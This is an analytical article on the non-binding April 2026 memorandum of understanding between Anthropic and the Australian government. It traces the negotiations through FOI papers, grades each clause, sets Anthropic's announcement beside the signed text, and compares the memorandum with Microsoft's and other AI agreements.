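# The April 2026 AI memorandum of understanding between Anthropic and the Australian government

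## The parties, the negotiations and the signing

On 1 April 2026 the Australian government and Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence (AI) company, signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra. It describes how they intend to work together on AI safety, economic data, research, skills, public services, energy and data centres. On the same day Anthropic announced AUD 3 million in API credits (prepaid use of its AI systems) for four Australian research institutions.

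A memorandum of understanding records what its parties intend to do. Some are in effect contracts, but this one (the MOU) is a statement of intent. The official text, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), ends by declaring that it "is not intended to have legal effect". Neither party could therefore expect a court to enforce it, and judging whether the MOU is working requires looking at what the two sides do.

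Former staff of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. The company is based in San Francisco and makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. The strongest Claude models are frontier models, meaning they are at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Few companies build such models, and those that do find out what a new one can do, and what harm it could help someone do, before any government does. That is one reason for a government to want an agreement with a developer. Investment is another, and it usually comes first in the Australian papers. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with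 Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), officials told ministers that Anthropic worked with organisations including the design company Canva, the data firm Quantium and the Commonwealth Bank, and that it had no government grants.

### The National AI Plan

The MOU carries out a promise in the National AI Plan, the AI policy that the Australian government released on 2 December 2025. Treasury (2026) officials later told the Treasurer that, under the plan, the government had chosen to keep existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI's risks.

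The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) sets out three goals for the government. "Capturing the opportunity" means attracting investment in data centres and networks and backing local researchers and firms. "Spreading the benefits" covers skills, small businesses, the regions, public services and workers' share of any productivity gains. Under "Keeping Australians safe", the government promised to keep its laws under review and to establish the Australian AI Safety Institute, a body within the industry department that studies AI capabilities, risks and harms. The plan's introduction cites a ranking that put Australia third in the world for use of Claude, after adjusting for population.

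The promise about companies takes up two sentences under Action 3, "Attract investment". Ministers wrote that Australia was "working towards collaborative arrangements with leading international and domestic AI companies". The purpose was to signal a willingness to partner with innovators, improve national AI capabilities and uphold Australian standards. The surrounding measures are meant to attract capital, for example by helping data centre projects with approvals. The department's page *About the arrangements*, which invites other companies to collaborate, lists four possible areas, with investment in AI infrastructure first and AI safety research last. The order of a bulleted list is weak evidence of priorities, but it is consistent with the emphasis on investment in the rest of the papers.

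On the same page the department states that these arrangements contain no financial commitments and no preferences in government purchasing. The plan also has no measure for assessing them. Its page on measuring success suggests national statistics, reports on jobs and skills, and surveys of AI adoption. These could show how AI is spreading through the economy, but not whether a particular company had done what it agreed to do.

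### From the first meeting to a final text

Most of what outsiders know about the negotiation comes from the FOI documents, government papers that three departments released, with redactions, under Australia's freedom of information law. In the earliest ministerial meeting they record, Andrew Charlton, the Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy, met Anthropic in the United States on 11 August 2025, almost four months before the plan came out. Charlton met Amodei at the India AI Impact Summit on 18 February 2026. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the purpose was to discuss Anthropic's plans for AI investment in Australia and to "progress discussions on the MoU", so the talks had begun by then.

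A draft of the memorandum also existed in February. Only its file name, "Draft AI MOU - Anthropic - February 2026", is public. It appears as an attachment to a later email in a second batch of papers, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Anthropic AI MOU* (2026). An email of 5 March in the same batch shows that the government had by then set a meeting with Amodei for Wednesday 1 April, which left the negotiators a little under four weeks. In the email, an official asked colleagues to help prepare the ministers who would join the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, at the meeting.

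Simon Writer, an acting deputy secretary of the industry department, dealt with Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs and a former director for cybersecurity policy at the White House. In an email dated 10 March, Writer asked for a time that week to continue with the MOU and discuss how it could recognise the government's proposed "Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers" (the Expectations). So far as the emails show, the government asked to include the Expectations, and did so late in the negotiations.

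On the afternoon of 11 March Jessica Foote, the acting head of the department's technology and digital policy division, asked staff to draft an edit to the MOU on this point, which Writer could send to Sellitto in the morning. The meeting with Anthropic was due at 9:30 am on 12 March. At 9:36 Michele Graham, another official, was still clearing the proposed approach, and wanted Writer to have the option of sharing the Expectations. At 9:47 someone asked urgently for a copy, and a colleague sent one at 10:03. Soon after midday Joel Einstein, who circulated notes of the meeting, told colleagues that the department had committed, without giving a date, to send Anthropic the draft Expectations.

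Officials wrote in their contribution to the ministers' brief that the department had consulted Anthropic while developing the Expectations. Such consultation is common, but it means Anthropic had seen the policy in development before promising to align with it, and could not easily claim later to be surprised by it. The government published the Expectations on 23 March, nine days before the signing.

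On the evening of Friday 13 March, Writer sent both sides an updated MOU and a confidentiality deed "for further discussion", and proposed to meet again the following Monday or Wednesday. Officials were expecting the outcome of another meeting with Anthropic on Wednesday 18 March. A deed is normally binding, which the MOU is not, and Anthropic may have wanted that protection before telling the government about weaknesses in unreleased models, though this is inferred from the type of document. The last three pages of this batch, which follow Writer's email, are blank except for the code for material obtained in confidence, and it is not clear from the FOI documents whether anyone signed the deed.

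The only full text of the MOU in that batch is undated and unsigned, and its clauses match the published ones word for word. Without an earlier version to compare it with, nobody outside the talks can tell what either side asked for and gave up.

With the text nearly settled, officials turned to a meeting on safety. On 24 March the acting head of the department's AI governance branch emailed Foote with suggestions for who should attend and which themes to raise. The department withheld the themes but released part of an undated agenda for a one-hour "Technical AI Safety Discussion" between the government and Anthropic. The agenda set aside fifteen minutes for how the company makes its models safe and monitors them after release. This included its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for adding safeguards as models become more capable, and "Constitutional AI", its method of training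 a model on written principles. Another fifteen minutes covered its dealings with governments, including how it would report a crisis that might affect public safety. The department withheld the next fifteen-minute item on national security grounds. In the released items, Anthropic explains its work while officials listen and ask questions, and no one tests a model.

Tim Ayres, Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, still had to approve the text. He was the senior of the two ministers involved. A submission in another release of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026) sought his agreement by 29 March, to allow signing on 30 March and an announcement on 1 April. The department's brief for its secretary, its most senior official, instead proposed that Ayres sign with Amodei at the 1 April meeting. Treasury was less involved,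 and on 30 March its officials could tell the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, only that they understood the MOU "may be signed" on 1 April.

### Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

During these weeks Anthropic was also in open conflict with the US government. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic's terms ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small website's summary of a later court opinion, gives the dates. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, put the demand to Amodei on 24 February, six days after Charlton's meeting in India. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems posed a supply chain risk,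 and on 6 March the department ordered the company's products out within 180 days. Anthropic sued. Treasury officials described this to Chalmers as "a contract dispute between both parties", which understated the conflict. Hegseth had designated the company a risk under two different laws, and the courts have so far split on the designations. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge struck down one on 27 August. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the judge found the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court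 had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

### What each side wanted

The clearest statement of aims is on the first page of the ministers' brief for 1 April, where the Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed three items under "What we want": to encourage Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia in line with the national interest, to recognise the signing, and to reinforce the importance of managing AI's impact on the economy and society. The list does not mention AI safety by name, but the suggested talking points do. In them, ministers were to say that they wanted to "turn intent into action in key areas like investment, safety and research". The omission from the list may not mean much, because officials wrote the page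 for a single meeting, when the MOU was already settled, and a list of what they wanted when the talks began might look different.

Under "What they want", officials wrote that Anthropic hoped to discuss Amodei's views on AI development and opportunities for investment in Australia. The department has redacted a second item. Sellitto had given more detail in a 17 March email asking for a meeting with Chalmers, writing that Anthropic looked forward to working with the government on AI safety, national security and the spread of AI "in line with Australian values", and to "exploring opportunities for compute" (computing capacity in data centres).

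The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the industry department released the same brief with different parts missing. Only the former's version, in *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), includes officials' statement that Anthropic had placed Australia high on its list of places to build data centres, as it looked beyond the United States to democracies that shared its values. At the time, the company was building its own data centres only in the United States. Ministers therefore knew when they met Amodei that the interest was mutual. According to press accounts, the main obstacle was copyright law.

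Officials also told ministers that the MOU would work like a "head agreement", and that Anthropic and particular departments might later make more detailed arrangements, for instance on AI safety or the use of AI in the public service. Treasury called it an "umbrella". On this view, much of the MOU's value would depend on agreements that did not yet exist.

How the government meant to get from one to the other is mostly hidden. Officials marked each gap with the section of the law they relied on, so a reader can tell roughly what kind of material is missing:

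| What is missing | Ground for withholding it |
|---|---|
| The second item under "What they want" | Internal deliberation |
| The "Sensitivities" section of the ministers' brief | Harm to international relations |
| Proposed themes for the safety meeting | National security and internal deliberation |
| A two-page paper headed "Anthropic AI MOU – Engagement Architecture" | Internal deliberation |

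The "Sensitivities" may include Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, which would fit the ground for withholding them, but this is a guess. The material withheld in the last row matters most to anyone following how the memorandum is carried out. The paper's title suggests that it set out who in government would deal with Anthropic on which issues. The Australian department also removed everything under the heading "Next steps for collaboration" in the secretary's brief.

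According to the ministers' brief, the government was open to similar arrangements with other leading AI companies. Toby Walsh, a professor of computer science at the University of New South Wales, thought it would need them. He told the AAP news agency's Wong and Shteyman (*'Better world'*) that the safety of Anthropic's models alone "won't be good enough", because Australians also use models from Google, OpenAI and others.

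### The day of the signing

Amodei was due to meet Albanese, Ayres and Charlton at 9:30 am on Wednesday 1 April. Ayres signed the published MOU for the Commonwealth, and Amodei signed it for Anthropic. Albanese did not sign it, although accounts of the day tend to focus on him and Anthropic (2026) wrote that Amodei met him "to formalize the agreement". The industry department represents the Commonwealth in the MOU, so that department and its minister are the ones to ask about progress.

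The memorandum is dated 1 April 2026, but Anthropic's announcement, which begins with the word "Today", is dated 31 March. Both dates refer to the same event, because 9:30 a.m. on 1 April in Canberra was 3:30 p.m. on 31 March in San Francisco.

Amodei also spoke at Parliament House that day with the economist Aruna Sathanapally, in a "fireside chat" at what ANU (2026) called the Anthropic Futures Forum. He warned that AI could serve surveillance states and said he did not want autocracies to be militarily more powerful than democracies. Wong and Shteyman reported that journalists could watch but news photographers were stopped at the door, and that Anthropic declined to comment on the ban. Chalmers's office had tentatively scheduled a meeting with Amodei for 5 pm, and the industry department's secretary was to attend a dinner with him.

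The two sides presented the MOU differently. Ayres and Charlton (2026) opened the government's announcement, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, by saying that the government "welcomes AI investment – on terms that work for Australians". They called the MOU the first arrangement signed under the National AI Plan. Ayres added that the country was "open for business" where investment matched its priorities and values. Anthropic put safety and research in its headline, and described the commitment to work with the Australian AI Safety Institute as central to the agreement.

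### The Sydney office

On 10 March, three weeks before the signing, Anthropic announced that it would open an office in Sydney, its fourth in the Asia-Pacific after Tokyo, Bengaluru and Seoul. The company said its first priority was to support business, startup and research customers in Australia and New Zealand. It also planned to deepen its engagement with Australian institutions, and promised that executives would visit at the end of March to "formalize some of these partnerships". Treasury officials attached the announcement to their brief for Chalmers, and Writer congratulated Sellitto on the news in their emails about the MOU.

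The office matters because almost everything in the MOU depends on people being available to meet, share data and run programs. Sellitto had negotiated for Anthropic, and his working day barely overlapped with Canberra's. An *Australian Financial Review* article of 25 March, which Treasury also attached, reported that the company was recruiting in Australia for public affairs, data centre engagement and corporate sales. Anthropic had already hired Jeffrey Bleich, a former US ambassador to Australia, as general counsel the year before. The newspaper expected Amodei to open the office and name a country head during the visit. In its post on the signing, though, Anthropic said it was still preparing to open the office and promised news of its local team and leadership "in the coming weeks".

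## What the text says, clause by clause

The MOU that Ayres and Amodei signed fits on two pages, with a third for the signatures. It has a short preamble about the National AI Plan, thirteen clauses in five numbered parts, and a closing statement. The table below covers each clause of the text published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, with a grade based on the clause's verb. In a "promise", a party will do something. In an "intention", it means to do something. In an "exploration", it looks for opportunities but has no duty to take up what it finds. A "view" calls for no action. The MOU has no tests for whether a clause has been carried out, so the last column suggests what evidence would show this.

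| Clause | Who acts | Wording | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.2 | Both | They "share a positive vision" of what responsible AI could do for growth, science and services, and see Australia as well placed to shape it | View | None needed |
| 1.3 | Anthropic | "is committed to upholding Australia's laws and values", to keep public acceptance of its investment | View | A clean legal record; "values" has no test |
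| 1.4 | Both | "intend to cooperate and align efforts" in the ways that follow | Intention | Delivery of the later clauses |
| 2.1 | Nobody named | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security bodies, including the Australian AI Safety Institute | Intention | Dates and subjects of meetings, documents handed over, any tests |
| 2.2 | Anthropic | "will also explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and work with researchers, including on AI safety | Exploration | Research agreements with named institutions; growth beyond the office already announced |
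| 3.1 | Nobody named | "Drawing on" the Economic Index to examine AI's effects, especially in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services | Intention | A study of those four sectors that uses the data |
| 3.2 | Anthropic | "recognises the importance" of more energy supply and transmission; "welcomes opportunities to engage" on planning | View | Submissions or meetings on energy planning |
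| 3.3 | Anthropic | "supports" the Expectations and "will align its Australian operations" with them | Promise | Each project compared with each expectation |
| 4.1 | Nobody named | "Forecasting infrastructure needs" for frontier AI in Australia and the region, and working on sustainable solutions | Intention | A written forecast with quantities and dates |
| 5.1 | Nobody named | "Powering" startups and "supporting" research, education and skills; this "could include" two named bodies | Intention | Programs, with numbers of firms and people reached |
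| 5.2, first half | Anthropic | "intends to take steps towards ensuring benefits" for local firms and researchers by giving access to its infrastructure | Intention | A list of who got access, and to what |
| 5.2, second half | Anthropic | "will promote and support skills development for workers" | Promise | Courses offered and workers trained |
| 5.3 | Nobody named | "Explore opportunities" to help the public service carry out its AI plan | Exploration | An agreement or trial with a named agency |

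The two bodies in clause 5.1 are the National AI Centre, which is part of the industry department and promotes the use of AI, and the Future Skills Organisation, which works on vocational training. The words "could include" mean that neither has to take part for the clause to succeed.

### What the verbs commit each side to

Clauses 2.1, 3.1, 4.1, 5.1 and 5.3 have no grammatical subject. They depend on clause 1.4, where "the parties intend to cooperate", so they are joint intentions even where one side would have to do most of the work. For the forecast in clause 4.1, for example, Anthropic knows how much computing capacity it expects to need, while governments and grid operators know more about where the power could come from. If no forecast appears, each party can say it was waiting for the other. Anyone carrying out the MOU would do well to start by making one official and one Anthropic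 employee responsible for each of these clauses.

Anthropic is the subject of the remaining clauses in Parts 2 to 5, and the government does not act alone in any clause. This fits how officials described the MOU to the head of their department, in a brief that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released. They wrote that it "sets out the Government's expectations about how Anthropic's investments should benefit" Australian AI. The natural first question is therefore what Anthropic has done, but the joint clauses also depend on public servants arranging meetings, requesting data and reading the results, which the government could fail to do.

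Clause 3.3 is the firmest in the MOU because it combines "will" with a published standard. Ayres and Charlton fairly called it a "commitment" and described much of the rest as intent or as "options for future collaboration". They also wrote that it covered "any future Australian operations", where the clause has "its Australian operations", but the difference matters little because Anthropic had not yet opened its Australian office. It is harder to tell whether "its Australian operations" includes rented data centre space. Officials noted in the ministers' brief that Anthropic builds some data centres itself and buys space in others. If rented space is excluded, Anthropic could comply with clause 3.3 while much of its Australian computing fell outside it, although the government could still hold the building's owner to the Expectations.

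The other two commitments that use "will" are weaker. A single online course would arguably satisfy the promise to "promote and support" workers' skills. In clause 2.2 Anthropic "will also explore opportunities" to expand its presence in Australia, but it had announced its Sydney office three weeks before the signing, so the opening of that office is poor evidence that the MOU has changed anything.

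Some clauses use strong verbs but commit the parties to little. Clause 5.3 mentions "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values" only as an example of what the parties might do while they explore ways to support the APS AI Plan, the government's plan for using AI in the Australian Public Service (APS). On its own, the phrase would be the most ambitious promise in the document. Clause 5.2 is similarly weak, stating only an intention to take steps towards ensuring a benefit. Its word "infrastructure" is also ambiguous. If it means computing capacity, Anthropic would have to provide some. If it includes the use of Claude over the internet, the API credits that the company announced on the day of the signing already count. The heading of Part 4, "Promoting supply chain security", could mislead because the part's only clause is the one on forecasting, which doesn't cover where chips or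 minerals come from.

The MOU's energy terms are weaker than what officials had sought. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' brief for Charlton's February meeting with Amodei, *Meeting with Anthropic* (2026), officials wanted to know whether Anthropic would repeat its US commitments to cover the costs of grid infrastructure, add new power generation, reduce strain on the grid and invest in local communities. None of these appears by name in the MOU. In clause 3.2 the company only recognises that Australia needs more energy supply and transmission, "with a focus on firmed renewables" (wind and solar power backed by storage or other plant so that supply is steady), and welcomes talks. Officials told ministers in a brief before the signing that Anthropic was extending to Australia its American pledge to pay its share of transmission and generation costs, but that pledge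 is not one of the MOU's terms. Ayres said in the announcement that the two sides were "securing investment into Australia's energy grid", but no clause secures any investment.

The released papers do not establish that Anthropic watered down a firmer government draft. In an email of 3 February, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026), Foote asked other departments for any "redline objections" to the final drafts within two days. Foote wrote that only minor changes had been made since the version those departments saw in 2025, some of them to match a letter of authority from the Prime Minister. On 6 February Candice El-Asmar, then in Charlton's office, sent Anthropic the text and reported that the government had accepted the company's changes "with only two minor exceptions". El-Asmar added that the government was "testing 5.3 as additional text", according to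 emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). Anthropic therefore edited the wording, and the government proposed clause 5.3, on the public service. The reference to the Expectations was probably added in March, also at the government's request. It is unknown who chose the words "explore" and "could include".

### The closing statement

A document's title does not settle whether a court would enforce it. According to Griffith University's guide *MOU vs Agreement*, a memorandum of understanding need not show an intention to create legal relations, "although this may also in fact occur". PwC's *Memorandum of understanding* identifies the two points of Australian law that matter most here: whether the parties meant to be bound, which courts assess objectively, and whether the terms are certain. This MOU would probably fail on both. The parties declare in the closing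 statement that they intend no legal effect, and a judge would struggle to decide whether a party had failed to "explore opportunities".

The MOU is a political commitment. DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department, uses that term for memoranda with other governments, which create no legal rights or obligations of their own. DFAT's guidance does not cover agreements with companies, but the same idea applies. A party that ignores the MOU risks embarrassment and a worse reception the next time it seeks an agreement. That may matter to Anthropic, which wants to build in Australia.

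The next sentence rules out "preferential treatment in Commonwealth procurement processes, grant programs, or regulatory decisions". This protects Anthropic's competitors, and it matters most for work under clause 5.3, because if Anthropic helps public servants pick "priority use cases" for AI, it will be well placed to sell them Claude afterwards. An agency that cited the MOU to skip a normal purchasing process would be acting against the text, as would a regulator that went easier on Anthropic because of the MOU. Purchasing records and regulators' decisions are worth checking, although no clause requires anyone to report on them.

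The government also kept its freedom to make similar agreements with other companies, and has since signed a memorandum with Microsoft (Merchant 2026, *Sovereignty through managed dependence*). The MOU does not "commit either party to future arrangements", though the parties "may establish separate arrangements" on particular subjects.

### The comparison with a head agreement

Officials had those separate arrangements in mind when they compared the MOU to a "head agreement". The comparison can mislead, because a head agreement in Commonwealth purchasing is usually a much stronger document. For example, under the Department of Finance's *Panel Head Agreement* (2026), a template for hiring professional contractors, Finance first signs a deed with each supplier. An agency that needs a contractor then sends the supplier an order, which forms a contract on the terms already settled in the deed.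 The deed has 35 clauses, including ones on each party's representatives, performance, reporting, disputes, termination and audit. An agency can buy quickly because it does not have to renegotiate these terms.

The MOU sets almost no terms for later agreements. It identifies subjects they might cover and states that they should be "consistent with this MOU". If the Australian AI Safety Institute wanted to test an unreleased model, it would still have to settle with Anthropic who gets access, for how long, under what security, and who may publish the results. Nothing obliges either side to start that negotiation. In the ministers' brief, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released, officials wrote only that departments and Anthropic would "possibly" negotiate further collaborations.

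Leaving the detail until later meant ministers could sign one short text in April without waiting for every department to agree on security rules and data formats. Specialised agreements can also change as the technology does. In February El-Asmar was already proposing separate meetings on the Safety Institute's "engagement model". The risk is that people treat the signing as a substitute for the later agreements. A practical way to judge the head agreement idea is to check how many later agreements exist, what subjects they cover, whether they are binding, and what each adds to the clause it is meant to carry out.

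### Anthropic's announcement beside the text

Anthropic's description of the MOU on the day of the signing is firmer than the text on some subjects and softer on others. The largest difference is on safety, where Anthropic wrote that it would "share our findings on emerging model capabilities and risks" and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". In a joint evaluation, a developer and a government body plan or run a test of a model together, with access given for that purpose.

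Clause 2.1 refers to "technical exchanges and collaborations" aimed at "a shared understanding" of what AI can do and what risks it brings. It doesn't mention findings or evaluations. A technical exchange is a meeting or document in which a developer tells a government body what it knows about its models, and the government need not test anything itself. The one-hour safety discussion that officials prepared in March would count. "Collaborations" could equally mean a joint evaluation or a workshop. An agreement can tie exchanges to testing more explicitly. Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that the company had pledged technical exchanges with Singapore's government for the purpose of evaluating its models.

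The MOU does not mention access to models. Anthropic added that its work with Australia "mirrors" its arrangements with safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, where "early access" had helped governments. Anthropic did not quite promise Australia early access, though a reader could easily take the statement that way.

According to the announcement, Anthropic will share data from its Economic Index with the government. The Index is Anthropic's published research on what people and businesses use Claude for, by task, occupation and place. Clause 3.1 refers only to "drawing on" the Index, which an official could do from a public report. "Share" suggests that Anthropic would hand something over, though the announcement doesn't specify whether the government would get anything that the public does not. Anthropic also promised in the announcement to collaborate on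 university research, whereas clause 2.2 says only that it will explore opportunities to do so.

The memorandum's wording on data centres is firmer than the announcement's. In the announcement, Anthropic said it was "exploring investments" in line with the Expectations, while under clause 3.3 it "will align" its operations with them. On training, Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it planned "to develop ways to advance" AI education in the workforce. Clause 5.2 is vague, but it does use the word "will".

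These differences soon disappeared from public accounts. Wong and Shteyman reported that "under the agreement" Anthropic would share findings and take part in evaluations, so their readers would reasonably have mistaken the announcement's promises for the MOU's terms. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources added to the confusion. Its page about the MOU includes technical exchanges and help in studying AI's economic effects among the things "Anthropic will" do, but the MOU's text leaves these to both parties.

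Someone judging delivery therefore has to assess separately whether the parties have done what the MOU sets out and whether Anthropic has done what it said it would. If, after a year, the company had briefed the Australian AI Safety Institute four times and the two had tested no model together, the parties would have carried out clause 2.1, but Anthropic would not have kept the promise in its announcement. It would be wrong to call this a breach of the MOU, but misleading to report that everything had gone as promised.

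Anthropic's announcement is a public promise and fairly good evidence of what the company intended. Anthropic published it on the day of the signing, chose the words without having to negotiate them, described the work with the Institute as central to the MOU, and introduced the data sharing with the phrase "Under the MOU". It would have difficulty arguing later that "collaborations" was never meant to include joint evaluations. However, the government did not sign the announcement, and a joint evaluation also needs the Institute's staff and time, so if none takes place, either side may be responsible.

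### What the text leaves out

Several things that would help an outsider to follow the MOU are missing from it:

| Missing | What follows |
|---|---|
| Deadlines | Work can stall indefinitely without anyone being late |
| A budget | Each activity depends on money and staff that a party finds elsewhere |
| Named contacts | Outsiders do not know whom to ask, and a change of staff can break the link |
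| A duty to report | Neither party has to tell Parliament or the public what it has done |
| A rule on publication | Outsiders cannot tell confidential work from no work |
| A dispute procedure | A disagreement goes to informal talks or to ministers |
| An end date or review date | Nobody ever has to decide whether the MOU has worked |

The memorandum contains no sum of money. Mediaweek's *Anthropic and Albanese shake hands on $555bn deal* nevertheless valued the agreement at A$555 billion and referred to "financial commitments" on renewable energy. The source of the figure is unclear. Walsh, the computer scientist, raised a more substantial complaint about money, urging the government to put real funding into AI rather than rely on a non-binding memorandum.

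The MOU's lack of legal force is a weak explanation for these gaps, since non-binding documents often avoid them. Not-for-profit Law, which advises Australian community organisations, describes the usual contents of such memoranda in two guides. *Memoranda of Understanding* (2023) lists each side's roles and responsibilities, ways of handling common problems, a start date, a review or end date, and the circumstances in which the arrangement may end early. *Memoranda of Understanding* (2025) lists the goals or expected benefits and, where appropriate, an intention to move to a separate binding agreement. By these standards the Anthropic MOU is thin. It has objectives, a start date and a clear statement of its legal status, but no division of responsibilities and no review.

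The best defence of the MOU is that the government never meant it to assign responsibilities. The industry department calls such arrangements "high-level", and some of the missing detail may exist elsewhere. The withheld "Engagement Architecture" paper may name contacts, and the confidentiality deed, if the parties signed it, may limit what they can publish. An official with access to those papers is better placed than the public to say who is responsible for what.

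Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thinks Australia should negotiate stronger memoranda with the leading AI companies that would give the government timely access to new models and ensure that Australian customers do not rank behind American ones. The April text has no such terms. It also does not mention copyright, although officials wanted to discuss Anthropic's difficulties with Australian copyright law at the February meeting.

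The parties would have to bargain seriously over access and copyright, but they could close most of the gaps in the table more easily because the closing statement already allows them to make separate arrangements. An exchange of letters could name a contact on each side, set a date for a yearly public report and schedule a review, without reopening any of the thirteen clauses.

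## Voluntary agreements compared with each other and with law

A government that wants something from an AI company can record a shared intention, sign a contract, attach conditions to an approval the company needs, or pass a law. Australia has used or proposed all four for AI and data centres.

| Instrument | What it can compel | Time to make | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Nothing | Weeks or months, with no vote in Parliament | Embarrassment, and a cooler reception next time |
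| Contract | Whatever the two sides agreed, and only from them | As long as the bargaining takes | Damages, termination, sometimes a court order to perform |
| Licence condition | Conduct connected with the permitted activity | Short if a law already gives the power | A fine, or loss of the permission |
| Statute | Anything within Parliament's powers, from every company it covers | Often a year or more | Civil or criminal penalties |

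A contract could in principle give the Australian AI Safety Institute access to an unreleased model for a fixed number of weeks, but the government would have to offer something in return, and the company could decline. A licence condition is harder to refuse because the company needs the permission, but it covers less. Anthropic can sell Claude to Australians from servers abroad without an Australian licence, so conditions on a data centre in Queensland could govern its power and water use but would be poorly suited to governing what a model can do. A statute can apply to companies that have signed no agreement, which addresses Walsh's complaint that making one company's models safe is not enough.

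### The Microsoft memorandum

The Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Microsoft on 23 April, three weeks after the Anthropic signing. Ayres signed both, and Jane Livesey, Microsoft's president for Australia and New Zealand, signed for the company. The Microsoft memorandum has fourteen clauses to Anthropic's thirteen and, like Anthropic's, is a statement of intent without legal effect.

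| Anthropic clause | Microsoft clause | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.3, shared vision, laws and values | 1.1 to 1.3 | None of substance |
| 1.4, the parties "intend to cooperate" | 3.1, for safety and security research only | Microsoft's other clauses mostly name who acts |
| 2.1, technical exchanges on safety | 3.2 | Microsoft "will engage" in exchanges and joint research, including on ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities |
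| 2.2, expansion and research | 2.1, 4.2 | Microsoft "intends to continue investing" in computing capacity; research support is something to explore |
| 3.1, Economic Index | None | Particular to Anthropic |
| 3.2, energy supply | 2.3 | Anthropic "recognises the importance" of more supply; Microsoft "will help to strengthen" it |
| 3.3, the Expectations | 2.2 | Microsoft "commits to meeting" them and describes its global approach as already consistent with them |
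| 4.1, forecasting infrastructure needs | 2.4 | Weaker for Microsoft, where the parties only "explore opportunities" to do it |
| 5.1, startups and skills | 4.1, 4.2 | The National AI Centre and Future Skills Organisation are definite partners, and unions join them |
| 5.2, access to infrastructure, workers' skills | 4.1, 4.2 | Microsoft's access programs are for startups, with no mention of researchers |
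| 5.3, public service | 4.3 | Microsoft works through an existing contract; only Anthropic's clause mentions models that "reflect democratic values" |
| None | 3.3 | Research on emotional dependency and overreliance on chatbots, especially among young people |
| None | 3.4 | Cyber security work with the Australian Signals Directorate and Home Affairs |

The closing statements are nearly identical, including the sentence that rules out preferential treatment. Microsoft's adds a sentence subjecting any later arrangement to "their own governance, approvals and legal review".

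The amount of shared wording suggests that the government works from a template. If so, the Economic Index and the phrase about democratic values are the parts most likely to be specific to Anthropic. But Anthropic's memorandum came first and the company had edited it, so phrases that now look like government boilerplate may have come from Anthropic.

Microsoft's memorandum uses firmer verbs than Anthropic's on safety, energy and skills, but that doesn't necessarily mean the government got a better deal from it. In six of the eleven clauses after Part 1, Microsoft undertakes to "continue" something. It has operated in the country for forty years and could satisfy much of that without doing anything new. Anthropic had no Australian office when it signed, so nearly anything it did there would be an addition. Microsoft's clauses are easier to check because many of the programs already exist,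 but they are weaker evidence that a memorandum changes a company's behaviour.

The contract in clause 4.3 is a "Volume Sourcing Arrangement" between a Microsoft affiliate and the Digital Transformation Agency, which handles the federal government's technology buying. Work with the public service can therefore go through a body that already has a governance framework. Clause 5.3 of the Anthropic MOU does not mention such a contract, so an agency interested in Claude has to start with the ordinary purchasing rules and find its own contact.

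The largest figures for Microsoft and Anthropic are outside their memoranda. According to Austrade's *Global AI leaders bet on Australia’s success*, a page by the government's trade and investment agency, Microsoft will invest A$25 billion by 2029 and train three million Australians in AI skills by 2028. Anthropic's largest figure is AUD 3 million in API credits.

Microsoft also has a later federal agreement. *Microsoft & Australia sign digital resilience deal* (Tarre, 2026) reported in June that Tony Burke, the Minister for Home Affairs, and Lisa Monaco, Microsoft's president of global affairs, had signed a memorandum on secure cloud services, cyber security, AI and the protection of critical infrastructure. Clause 3.4 of the April text had mentioned cooperation with Burke's department on digital resilience, and the agreement followed within seven weeks. Officials had roughly this sequence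 in mind for the Anthropic MOU. But the follow-up was another memorandum, and Microsoft's existing work with Home Affairs probably made it easier to reach.

### South Australia, Singapore and Canada

South Australia's premier, Peter Malinauskas, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a memorandum in San Francisco in August 2026. Godde reported in *Premier pens deal with ChatGPT developer on US trip* that it was thought to be the first between an Australian state or territory and a major AI company. Malinauskas said it aimed to support skills, local research and investment and to spread AI's benefits. He said any project would be "human-led" and subject to the usual legal, privacy, security and procurement safeguards. As Malinauskas described it, the memorandum resembles Part 5 of the Anthropic MOU but has no equivalent of Part 2, since he did not mention testing models or sharing findings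 about their risks.

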